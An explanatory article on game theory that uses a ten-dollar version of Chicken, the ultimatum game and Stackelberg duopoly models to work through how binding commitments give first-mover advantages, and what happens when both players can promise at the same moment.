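# Binding promises and first-mover advantage in Chicken and ultimatum games

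## What are Chicken and the ultimatum game, and what counts as a binding promise?

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Some of its simplest models concern bargaining, where two people both gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. In several of these models, a player does better by giving up freedom. If one player visibly cannot accept less than a large share, the other must choose between a small share and nothing, and does better by taking the small share. Game theorists call such a restriction a commitment, or binding promise, and they call the extra payoff to whoever makes it first a first-mover advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic treatment in the 1950s. The obvious difficulty is that both players can usually bind themselves, and if both commit to large shares, their demands exceed the total available.

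Chicken is named after a contest between drivers. Two cars head for a single-lane bridge from opposite directions, and each driver can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and the other wins. If both swerve, neither wins or loses face. If both go straight, they crash, which is worse for each than being the chicken. Each driver therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Bertrand Russell compared the game to nuclear brinkmanship, and biologists call it Hawk–Dove, in which two animals can each fight over a resource or back off. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one.

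The other model is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to divide a sum of money, p, into two non-negative shares, x for herself and y for the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) writes the payoffs as δx and δy, where δ is 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if the responder rejects. Chicken is symmetric and its players choose at the same moment, whereas in the ultimatum game the players have different roles and the proposer moves first.

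### The ten-dollar game

A division problem can have exactly the structure of Chicken. Suppose two players have ten dollars to share, and each chooses to insist or yield without seeing the other's choice. A player who insists demands eight dollars. A player who yields takes whatever the other leaves, or half if both yield. Each cell of the table lists the first player's dollars first.

| | Second player insists | Second player yields |
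|---|---|---|
| **First player insists** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **First player yields** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each player ranks the outcomes 8 > 5 > 2 > 0, just as the drivers rank winning, tying, losing and crashing. Insisting corresponds to going straight, and yielding to swerving. Any numbers in the same order would make a game of Chicken. The last inequality matters most for what follows. A player who gives way to an opponent who stands firm gets two dollars, the *concession payoff*, which is better than the zero each gets in an *impasse*, where both stand firm and reach no agreement. If giving way cost a dollar instead of earning two, insisting would be the better choice whatever the other player did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody could then win by being stubborn, because the other player would have no reason to yield.

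Suppose each player cares only about the number of dollars he or she can expect. The usual tool for working out what they should do is the *Nash equilibrium*, a choice for each player such that nobody gains by changing only their own. One player insisting while the other yields is an equilibrium, because the insister would drop from eight dollars to five by yielding, and the yielder would drop from two to zero by insisting. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both yield, either player could get eight dollars instead of five by switching to insisting, and if both insist, either could get two dollars instead of nothing by switching to yielding. So there are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice (game theorists call these "pure"), with payoffs of 8 and 2 or 2 and 8.

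There is also a *mixed equilibrium*, in which the players choose at random with set probabilities. A player will randomise only if both actions pay the same on average, and that depends on how often the other player insists. Call this probability q. Then:

- insisting pays 8 × (1 − q), because it earns eight dollars against a yielder and nothing against an insister;
- yielding pays 2q + 5 × (1 − q), which is 5 − 3q.

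The two expected payoffs are equal when 8 − 8q = 5 − 3q, so q = 0.6. If each player insists with probability 0.6, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 dollars. Both insist 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which produces an impasse. One insists and the other yields 48% of the time, and both yield 16% of the time. On average, the pair loses $3.60 of its ten dollars.

The 0.6 comes from two differences in the table. A player gains 3 by insisting against a yielder (8 rather than 5) and 2 by yielding to an insister (2 rather than 0). The equilibrium probability of insisting is the first gain divided by the sum of both, 3/(3 + 2). A worse impasse therefore makes the players insist less often, by enough to raise their expected payoffs. If an impasse cost each of them ten dollars, each would insist with probability 3/(3 + 12) = 0.2, impasse would occur only 4% of the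 time, and each would expect $4.40.

### Why Chicken does not settle who gives way

The case for Nash equilibrium as a prediction is modest. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that players could not all believe a forecast that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then prefer to do something else. This argument is powerful when a game has only one equilibrium. In the ten-dollar game, it rules out a confident prediction of 5 and 5 but leaves three equilibria. The payoffs give no basis for choosing between the two unequal ones, since the players' positions are identical and any reason for the first player to yield is equally a reason for the second. The mixed equilibrium is symmetric, but each player expects less from it than from a fair split.

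Schelling described the same indeterminacy from the players' point of view. One player concedes because he thinks the other will not, and she does not concede because she thinks he will, and so on without end. Wherever they settle, both know that at least one of them would have conceded more to avoid losing the deal.

Features of a situation other than its payoffs can lead both players to expect the same equilibrium. Schelling called attention to these features, now known as focal points. Myerson illustrates them with a close relative of Chicken, in which two people each claim or defer over an asset worth 99, and each lose 1 if both claim it. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims with probability 0.99 and has an expected payoff of zero. The two unequal equilibria resemble property ownership, because everyone understands that one person owns the asset, so that person claims it and the other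 defers. Convention determines who claims and who defers, and the opposite convention would be just as stable. In most animal contests over territory, the owner fights and the intruder leaves, but in one kind of spider the occupant leaves when an invader appears. A coin toss could also settle the ten-dollar game. If both players saw it and took it to decide who insists, neither would gain by ignoring it, each would have an expected payoff of five dollars before the toss, and they would never reach an impasse.

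A binding promise can also break the tie. Unlike a convention, a binding promise is something a player can make deliberately, for private gain.

### Threats that nobody believes

Nash equilibrium has a different problem in the ultimatum game, where Güth and Kocher note that every possible division is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose the sum is ten dollars and the responder plans to refuse anything below four, his *minimum acceptable offer*. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly four, since a smaller offer earns her nothing and a larger one gives away more than she needs to. The responder cannot do better either, because rejecting four would leave him with nothing. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold.

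Most of these equilibria depend on a plan that the responder would not carry out. If the proposer offers one dollar anyway, a responder who cares only about money will take it rather than get nothing. Real responders often refuse, but that is evidence about their motives, not a flaw in the argument. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a similar non-credible threat, in which an established firm warns that it will fight any newcomer, and the newcomer stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the firm would do better to accommodate a newcomer that did enter.

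In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. One finds them by working backwards from the last decision. In the ultimatum game, the responder decides last. He accepts every positive offer but is indifferent to an offer of zero, so there are two solutions. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes both for a game with 100 units to divide. In one, the proposer keeps all 100 and the responder accepts every offer. In the other, she keeps 99 and he accepts every offer except zero. If they were dividing $10 in whole dollars, she would keep $10 or $9.

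When both players choose at once in Chicken, there is no later move to reason back from, so the refinement doesn't rule out any of the three equilibria of the ten-dollar game.

The responder's threshold of four fails because he can still abandon it. Skyrms (2014) observes in *Fairness and commitment* that a responder who could commit to a minimum share beforehand, and make it known, would become the one who gives the ultimatum.

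### What makes a promise binding

Schelling defined the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more is useless, since the seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he will walk away, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

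A player can bind herself to one choice by attaching a large enough penalty to the other, even if the other remains physically possible. How large the penalty must be depends on the game. In the ten-dollar game, a player who wants to bind herself to insisting needs a penalty for yielding of more than two dollars. With a penalty of one dollar, she would still yield to an opponent who insists, since one dollar is better than none. With a penalty of three, she would lose a dollar by yielding, so she would hold firm. Experimenters can instead make the other choice impossible. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), by Chlaß and Miettinen, players who choose a commitment level cannot revoke it, and no division that gives them less can go through.

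The house buyer's commitment is unconditional because it fixes what he will do whatever the seller does. A threat fixes how one will respond to the other party. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reserved the word for a declaration that, if the other party misbehaves, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour is making a threat in this sense. A promise in the everyday, friendly sense also fixes conduct that its maker may later regret, but for the other party's benefit. A borrower's promise to repay is an ordinary example. Schelling counted the "right" to be sued as valuable because nobody lends to a person whom no court can hold to the debt. A kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner has a problem because the prisoner cannot make a binding promise to stay silent, even though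 both would gain from that silence.

Threats and promises are harder to separate than they seem. A government that wants spies to give themselves up must both threaten relentless pursuit and promise immunity to those who come forward, because neither works alone. Schelling tried several definitions of a promise, found trouble with each, and concluded that threats and promises are best treated as aspects of a single tactic of self-commitment. The term "binding promise" therefore covers unconditional commitments, threats and friendly promises. A binding promise is a *conditional promise* when its content depends on what the other player does or promises.

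We can use the ten-dollar game to put a dollar value on each of these. Suppose a player could see the other's choice before acting, and announced one of the following in advance.

| Announcement | Cost of keeping to it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "I will insist whatever you do." | $2 if the other insists, otherwise nothing | Unconditional commitment |
| "If you insist, I will insist too." | $2 (0 instead of 2) | Threat |
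| "If you yield, I will yield too." | $3 (5 instead of 8) | Friendly promise |
| "If you yield, I will insist." | Nothing (8 is better than 5) | Warning |

A *warning* only tells the other side what one would want to do anyway. In Schelling's usage, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. Warnings don't need to be binding, though they may still need proof. The other three announcements can each require a player to act against his or her own interest, and unless something holds the player to them, they are *cheap talk*, words that leave every payoff unchanged. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service when complaining would be more trouble than it is worth. The company realizes this and provides bad service despite the threat.

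A *bluff* is a false claim to be bound, or a false claim that carrying out a threat would hurt the person making it less than it really would. A successful bluff affects the opponent as a real commitment would, so Collins requires a commitment to be observable as well as irreversible. If opponents cannot check, anyone can claim to have thrown away the steering wheel. Few promises outside a model fully meet both conditions. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most of the devices they use are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available.

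## Why does the player who is bound first win?

Suppose the first player in the ten-dollar game irrevocably binds herself to insist, and the second player learns of it before he chooses. This rules out the two outcomes in which she yields, so he can either insist and get nothing or yield and get two dollars. If he cares only about his own money, he yields and she gets eight dollars.

She can work this out beforehand by reasoning backwards from his choice. If she binds herself to insist, he yields and she gets $8. If she binds herself to yield, he insists, because $8 is better than $5, and she gets $2. If she does not bind herself, they play the original game, whose three equilibria are worth $8, $3.20 and $2 to her. Binding herself to insist therefore secures her best outcome, $8.

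The player who binds herself first gains because doing so changes the other player's best reply. Her payoff from each outcome is no higher than before, and she has one fewer action. Before she was bound, insisting was his better choice if he thought the chance of her insisting was below 60%, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. Once she is bound to insist, that chance is 100%, and insisting would cost him two dollars.

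A three-dollar penalty for yielding, which is enough to bind her, has the same effect as removing the action. The table becomes:

| | Second player insists | Second player yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First player insists** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **First player yields** | −1, 8 | 2, 5 |

Insisting is now better for her in both columns (0 against −1, and 8 against 2). The second player can see that, so he yields, and the game has only one equilibrium. She never incurs the penalty. He only needs to know about it, so the device works even if they then choose at the same moment.

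Losing an option can help a player in a game, though it never helps someone who is deciding alone, leaving aside the trouble of making up one's mind. Osborne (2017) makes this point in *ECO316*, a lecture on applied game theory, with the example of an established firm whose threat to fight a newcomer is not credible. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the firm gets 2. If it enters, it gets 2 and the firm gets 1 when the firm acquiesces, and both get 0 when they fight. The newcomer therefore enters. If the firm cannot acquiesce, the newcomer stays out, which raises the firm's payoff from 1 to 2. The newcomer would much prefer the firm to keep the option. Osborne compares this preference with Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

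How much the second player loses in the ten-dollar game depends on what would have happened otherwise. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the first player's promise raises her payoff from $3.20 to $8 and lowers his from $3.20 to $2. Their total rises from $6.40 to $10 because the promise removes the risk of impasse. Compared with a coin toss that both players obey, the promise moves $3 from him to her and leaves the total unchanged.

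### The house buyer and the first firm offer

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled in 1993 that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it in practice. Myerson quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of being able to make firm commitments.

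The house buyer in the 1956 essay is in the same position as the first player in the ten-dollar game. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he has bet $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling compared the bet with another way the buyer could make $16,000 his true limit. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, and he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. The bet penalises him only if he pays more than $16,000, so at that price he still gets a house worth $20,000 to him and comes out $4,000 ahead.

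The forfeit has to be at least as large as what the buyer would gain by breaking his promise. At a price just above $16,000, he would still gain almost $4,000 from the purchase. If he stood to lose only $3,000, he would be willing to pay up to $17,000, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that amount.

Bets of this kind are awkward to arrange, so Schelling also imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. The buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", and the bargaining is over, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If each knows the other's limit, all that matters is making the first firm offer. The outcome is then entirely up to the other party, who chooses to accept. If only some people belong to this culture, and everyone knows who they are, members have an advantage over outsiders because only members can use these words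 to make a binding offer.

Schelling used a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance," to describe the position in which a commitment puts the other side. Courts ask which party had the last clear chance to prevent a collision, since one may lose the power to avoid it before the other does. If a driver speeds up until she cannot stop, and her opponent realizes it, he has the last clear chance. In a footnote, Schelling suggested that the right of way might go to the first driver to become visibly insured against every consequence of a crash. That driver would have no reason to avoid a crash, so the other would have to yield. The other driver could not buy the same insurance, because no company would sell it to him once the first was covered.

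Schelling himself pointed out a weakness in the buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The third party then has reason to agree, which would put the buyer and seller back where they started. Because the bet only threatens to transfer money between people, anyone who can bring all of them into the negotiation can undo it. The bet is harder to undo if reaching the third party is expensive, or if the buyer has made bets with so many people that the seller cannot afford to approach them all. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

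Negotiators can also bind themselves in other ways. A board of directors may authorize a buyer's agent to pay at most $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. Union leaders who want $2 an hour but expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would fail to get close to $2. Management then knows that the leaders might lose their positions if they accepted much less. Schelling said only that leaders plausibly run such campaigns to bind themselves. An observer can seldom tell whether negotiators have bound themselves deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

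### The ultimatum game and its reversal

The rules of the ultimatum game make the proposer's offer final, so she is bound to it like a buyer who has said "cross my heart" when naming a price. This is why she can keep nine or all ten of the ten dollars. If she could make a second offer after a refusal, the responder would have a reason to refuse the first.

Now suppose the responder binds himself before the proposer makes her offer. He commits to rejecting anything below nine dollars, and she knows it. She offers nine, because that leaves her one dollar and a lower offer would leave her nothing. She still makes the offer and he still answers it, but he now has the advantage she had. Unlike her promise, which fixes a division, his fixes a rule for answering any division she proposes. A promise to reject every offer would be useless to him, because it would give her no reason to offer more.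 His promise is also a threat in Schelling's sense, since turning down eight dollars would cost him eight dollars.

Chlaß and Miettinen work through a version with twelve euros in which an impasse leaves the proposer with two euros and the responder with nothing. They assume that a player who is indifferent chooses whatever avoids waste. Without commitments, the proposer should keep all twelve euros. If only the responder can commit, and he commits to a minimum of *c* euros, the payoffs are:

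- 12 − *c* for the proposer and *c* for the responder, if *c* is 10 or less;
- 2 for the proposer and 0 for the responder, if *c* is more than 10.

The responder's payoff rises with *c* up to ten euros and then drops to zero, so he should demand exactly ten. The proposer ends up with two euros, the same as she would get from an impasse. Any commitment is limited by what the other player would get from an impasse. If the responder binds himself to demand eleven, the proposer does better by refusing, and he gets nothing.

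Their experiment also separates deciding first from being seen to decide first. In both versions, the responder chooses his minimum acceptable offer before the proposer makes her proposal. In the ordinary ultimatum game, she does not learn his choice, so it cannot influence her offer, and the prediction is the same as if he decided last. In the commitment version, she sees his minimum before making her offer, and the predicted advantage moves to him.

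The proposer can therefore do better when she is unable to learn the responder's minimum. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2007) consider a proposer who can find out the minimum for free before she makes an offer. Knowing it lets her choose the best offer, so in theory she looks. The responder can count on this, so he sets a high minimum and gets the larger share. In *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen (2007) uses a related model in which behaviour evolves over time, and finds that responders get more of the sum when proposers are more likely to learn the minimum correctly and when learning it costs less.

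The reversal also occurs in longer negotiations. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns making offers until one is accepted, and each values a dollar received one round later at only δ dollars today. The player who makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9 and the sum is ten dollars, these shares are $5.26 and $4.74. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* lets the players make costly commitments before the offers. The first proposer has no use for a commitment, because she can offer the other player the share he has committed to and keep the rest. He therefore commits to the largest share she will concede rather than wait for another round. As the cost of committing shrinks towards zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the shares approach Rubinstein's with the players swapped. In the example, the first proposer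 would get $4.74.

### Conditions for the argument

*From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) sets the same two conditions as Collins, that the commitment is irreversible and that the other side can learn of it. It mentions William the Conqueror, who, according to the Battle Abbey chronicle, ordered his soldiers to burn their ships after landing in England in 1066. The other player must also still be free to give way and must prefer the payoff from conceding to an impasse.

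A player who makes a reversible promise can end up worse off than if she had said nothing. Suppose the first player announces that she will insist, the second player then makes a final choice, and she can still change her mind afterwards. If he insists, she has to choose between zero and two dollars, so she yields and he gets the eight dollars. Because her announcement did not bind her, he was in effect the first to move.

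A promise cannot change what the other player does if he does not know about it. It can still hurt the person who made it, who can no longer take two dollars if the other player insists. Schelling called an unseen commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. A promise is equally useless if the other player learns of it only after making an irreversible choice. For example, in the "cross my heart" culture, two people bargaining by letter may each sign a final offer before receiving the other's.

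The same problem arises if the other player has already committed to insisting, because a matching commitment from her would leave her with nothing instead of two dollars. A good defence for a player who expects a threat is therefore to do what the threat is meant to prevent, or become bound to do it, before the threat is made. Schelling's example is a police officer with a pad of numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. By writing down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the officer makes any threat from the driver pointless.

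Finally, the other player has to care only about his own payoff. Schelling allowed for this by noting that the buyer's bet would fail if an enraged seller kept the house out of "sheer spite". Suppose the first player in the ten-dollar game has committed to demanding eight dollars, and the second would pay up to *s* dollars to deprive her of one dollar. Yielding gives him two dollars but gives her eight, so it is worth 2 − 8*s* to him, while an impasse is worth zero. He will insist if *s* is greater than 0.25. If she demanded only six dollars and left him four, *s* would have to exceed two-thirds. A player who suspects resentment should therefore commit to a smaller demand.

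That suspicion would often be right. Chlaß and Miettinen note that responders in ultimatum experiments are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less, which includes two dollars out of ten. Those responders face a person who chose to make a low offer, which may anger them more than a low offer that someone could not avoid. But a player who binds herself to insist has also made a choice, and the other player may resent it or refuse to concede on principle. The best-reply argument shows what he loses by refusing, but whether he will accept that loss depends on his motives.

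### Stackelberg leaders, and games where it is better to follow

Economists had studied the gain from moving first well before Schelling. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that sell the same product. One firm, the leader, fixes its output before the other, the follower. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) requires the leader's commitment, like any binding promise, to be irrevocable and visible to the follower before the follower chooses.

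In an example from Osborne's lecture, two firms each earn a profit per unit of 60 minus the total number of units they both make. If they choose at the same time, each makes 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400. If the first firm can commit to 30 units, the second firm's best reply is 15. The profit per unit falls to 15, so the first firm earns 450 and the second earns 225. As in the ten-dollar game, the first firm gains because its commitment gives the other side a reason to take less.

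A Stackelberg leader, though, needs to stay bound even after its commitment has worked. Once the follower has settled on 15 units, the leader could raise its profit to about 506 by cutting its own output to 22.5. Osborne explains that the leader is better off without this opportunity. If it could adjust at the end, the follower would effectively become the leader, and the original leader would earn 225, less than the 400 from simultaneous choice. A player who has bound herself to insist needs the commitment only in case the other player insists too, because she would choose to insist anyway if he yielded.

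Conitzer's small example makes the temptation easy to see. The first player chooses a row and the second a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the first player whatever the second does, so with simultaneous choices she plays up, he plays left, and each gets 1. If she can commit to down, he plays right and she gets 2. Just saying that she will play down achieves nothing, because he knows she would switch to up and get 3. In the ten-dollar game, a player who says "I will insist" would at least want to keep her word if the other believed her. He still has little reason to believe her, since she would like him to yield whether or not she intended to insist, and he can say the same to her.

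A leader can sometimes do even better by committing to play each move with a set probability. If the first player in Conitzer's game commits to playing down 51% of the time, the second player still prefers right, and the first player's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. She can get as close as she likes to 2.5 by moving the probability closer to one half. Randomizing doesn't help in the ten-dollar game. A player who commits to insisting with any probability *p* above 0.6 makes the other yield and expects 5 + 3*p* dollars, which is highest when she always insists.

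Osborne also gives a general result for any simultaneous game with an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and the second player has only one best reply to the first player's action. If the first player moves before the second, she can choose that same action, and he will give the same reply. She therefore gets at least her payoff from that equilibrium, and more if another action serves her better. In the ten-dollar game, this guarantees her the eight dollars.

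The result does not cover Matching Pennies. In this game, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show each side half the time, which gives each an expected payoff of zero. A player who has to show her coin first loses the dollar for certain, because she needs to be unpredictable and her opponent has already seen her move. She would break even on average if she could commit to the fifty-fifty probabilities without revealing which side she would show. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in general, leaders who can commit to probabilities do at least as well as they would in the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

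Doing at least as well as in a simultaneous game does not mean doing better than the follower. van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, study two firms that sell similar products and compete by setting prices. Here is a case of their model with no production costs, in which each firm sells 100 units, minus its own price in dollars, plus 0.9 times its rival's price:

| | Price | Profit |
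|---|---|---|
| Each firm, choosing at the same time | $91 | $8,264 |
| Leader | $122 | $8,834 |
| Follower | $105 | $10,990 |

The leader binds itself to a high price because it knows that the follower will respond by raising its own. Both firms earn more than they would if they chose prices at the same time, but the follower gains more because it can undercut the leader.

*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that the follower in a symmetric game between two firms earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both had chosen simultaneously. This holds if the simultaneous game has a single symmetric equilibrium and the profit from a firm's best reply either always rises or always falls as its rival's choice increases. Price competition is an example of the first case and output competition of the second. The ten-dollar game resembles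 output competition, because the player who moves second gets $2, compared with $3.20 in the mixed equilibrium.

Von Stackelberg already saw that these payoffs make it hard to say who will lead. Firms that compete on price would each rather wait for the other to commit, but firms that compete on output each want to commit first, which can lead to what van Damme and Hurkens call a "Stackelberg war" over the leader's position.

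## What happens when both players promise at the same moment?

Members of Schelling's "cross my heart" culture can fail to reach a deal when they bargain by letter, because an offer binds its writer on signing but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs a final offer of $16,000 and the seller, who has not yet received it, signs one of $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred any price in between to no sale. It makes no difference who signed first. Promises are simultaneous here whenever each player makes one without knowing whether the other has, even if they make them days apart.

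Before signing, each person has to consider how likely it is that the other has already signed, or will sign before hearing the news. Schelling thought that a person known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from signing. Ignorance can help a seller in the same way. If the buyer knows that his binding ceremony would be unrecognisable to the seller, he also knows that only his own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

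When both sides can commit but fear a stalemate, they may prefer to give up that ability. Negotiators often bind themselves by staking their reputation on a public demand, which works only if the public learns both the demand and the final outcome. Schelling suggested that two sides that fear binding themselves at the same time might agree to keep their talks secret.

### One round of promises in the ten-dollar game

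We can calculate how large this danger is from the payoffs of the ten-dollar game. We give the two players one chance to bind themselves before they play, and we assume that a commitment never fails and can't be revoked. At the same moment, each player either commits to insisting or waits, and both then learn what the other did. If one commits and the other waits, the one who waited yields. If both wait, they play the ten-dollar game as before, and each expects to get *v* dollars from it.

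| | Second player commits | Second player waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First player commits** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **First player waits** | 2, 8 | *v*, *v* |

As long as *v* is between two and eight dollars, this is another game of Chicken, in which committing corresponds to going straight and waiting to swerving. (A player could also commit to yielding, but waiting is never worse. It earns the same two dollars against a player who has committed to insisting, and at least as much in every other case.)

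Like the original game, the promise round has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, and one symmetric equilibrium in which both randomise. To find the symmetric one, let *c* be the probability that the other player commits. Then:

- committing pays 8 × (1 − *c*);
- waiting pays 2*c* + *v* × (1 − *c*).

These are equal when *c* = (8 − *v*)/(10 − *v*). Putting this value into the first line gives each player's expected payoff, 16/(10 − *v*).

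If the players use the mixed equilibrium whenever both wait, *v* is $3.20. Each then commits with probability 4.8/6.8, or about 71%, and expects to receive 16/6.8, or about $2.35. Both commit 49.8% of the time, which causes an impasse. Both wait 8.7% of the time, and 36% of those cases also end in impasse because both players then insist. The total risk of impasse is therefore 53%, compared with 36% when neither player can promise anything. On average, the pair loses $5.29 of its ten dollars.

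The opportunity to promise has cost each player 85 cents. Either would still be foolish to give it up alone, because the other could then commit safely and leave her with two dollars. Both would gain from a rule that stopped either from promising, which is the purpose of the secrecy agreement Schelling described.

The problem remains even with a better fallback. Suppose that if both players wait, they will toss a coin to decide who insists, and both will obey the result. Now *v* is $5, and the table for the promise round is identical to the table for the ten-dollar game. Each player commits with probability 0.6 and expects $3.20, and they reach an impasse 36% of the time. Each would have expected $5 from the coin toss, but a player who expects the other to wait can get $8 by committing.

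### Adding more rounds

If both players wait, they could get further chances to promise. The value of each round becomes the *v* of the round before it, so the same formula gives the result for any number of rounds.

| Promise rounds available | Chance that each commits in the first round | Expected payoff for each | Total risk of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.20 | 36.0% |
| One | 70.6% | $2.35 | 52.9% |
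| Two | 73.8% | $2.09 | 58.2% |
| Three | 74.7% | $2.02 | 59.5% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | $2.00 | 60.0% |

Further chances to commit make the players less patient, because a player who waits has to face the same contest again. Each added round lowers the value of reaching the next one, which makes committing at once more attractive. As rounds are added, the expected payoff falls towards two dollars, which is what a player would get by always giving way.

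If an impasse cost each player more, say ten dollars, their expected payoffs would fall more slowly as rounds of promises were added, but would still approach two dollars. Each player would expect $4.40 without promises and $3.85 with one round, while the risk of impasse would rise from 4% to about 8%.

All these figures are for players who use the symmetric equilibrium in every round. It is natural to assume this of strangers in identical positions with nothing to tell them apart, but the rules of the game don't require it.

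### Who gains when nobody is first?

When both players promise at the same moment, neither can commit before the other, so neither can be sure of getting eight dollars by acting quickly. The unequal outcomes are still equilibria, however. If the first player commits and the second waits, she gets eight dollars and he gets two. She would drop to *v* by waiting instead, and he would drop to nothing by committing too, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true with the roles reversed.

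An unequal outcome now depends on an expectation instead of a sequence of moves. The second player waits because he believes that the first will commit, although he has not seen her do it. A reputation for stubbornness, a difference in rank or a local custom could produce that belief. So could a coin toss, if both players see the result before the promise round. A toss after the round is much less useful, as the earlier calculation showed.

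Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme (2004), in *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise*, found the same inequality in a game with many possible demands. Two people have to divide a sum whose size is uncertain. In John Nash's 1953 model, both name their demands before learning the size, and the uncertainty leaves a single efficient solution, which is an equal split if the two are in identical positions. Güth and colleagues added the option to stay silent until the size is known. This produces two equilibria, and in each, one player commits and gets almost everything. When one player is expected to wait, the other can safely make a large demand.

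In the symmetric equilibrium, the players are treated equally only on average, before play begins. With one promise round and a *v* of $3.20, they split the money five and five in 1.4% of cases, compared with 16% when they cannot promise. In about 46% of cases, one player gets eight dollars and the other gets two. In the rest, neither gets anything. Most of each player's average payoff of $2.35 comes from the chance of winning eight dollars, and both would be better off with the coin toss.

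Letting one player promise first can benefit the pair as a whole. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) reach a general result of this kind for games in which two players take turns and can see every earlier move. Before play begins, a mediator who does not know the payoffs invites the players to commit at each of their decision points. If the mediator takes the decision points in a suitable order, the outcome is always efficient, meaning that no other outcome would give both players more. In one of their examples, two coalition parties each get 3 if both support the other's favourite law and 1 if both refuse. If the parties promise one after another, in any order, each gets 3, whereas simultaneous promises can lead to 3 each but also have an equilibrium in which each gets 1.

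### Choosing when to move

In 1990 the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed a model in which the players decide who leads. Each player must act in exactly one of two periods. A player who acts early does not know whether the other is also acting early. A player who waits sees any early action before choosing a reply. The promise round in the ten-dollar game is a small example.

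Osborne's two firms, which compete on output, fit this model well. Suppose each firm can either commit to producing the leader's 30 units or wait. If both commit, they produce 60 units in total, which reduces the profit per unit to zero.

| | Second firm commits | Second firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm commits** | 0, 0 | 450, 225 |
| **First firm waits** | 225, 450 | 400, 400 |

This is also a game of Chicken, but a much milder one, since a firm gains only 50 by committing against a rival that waits. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm commits 18% of the time, and both commit only about 3% of the time. In the ten-dollar game a player gains $4.80 by committing against a player who waits, and risks only the $2 from conceding. The danger of simultaneous promises therefore depends on how much a player gains by committing alone compared with how much they lose when both commit.

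Hamilton and Slutsky let firms commit to any quantity. In equilibrium, either firm can be the leader, or both can commit at once to the ordinary 20 units and earn 400 each. Simultaneous promises can lead to an equal outcome with no waste here because 20 units each was already an equilibrium of the original game, whereas five dollars each is not an equilibrium of the ten-dollar game.

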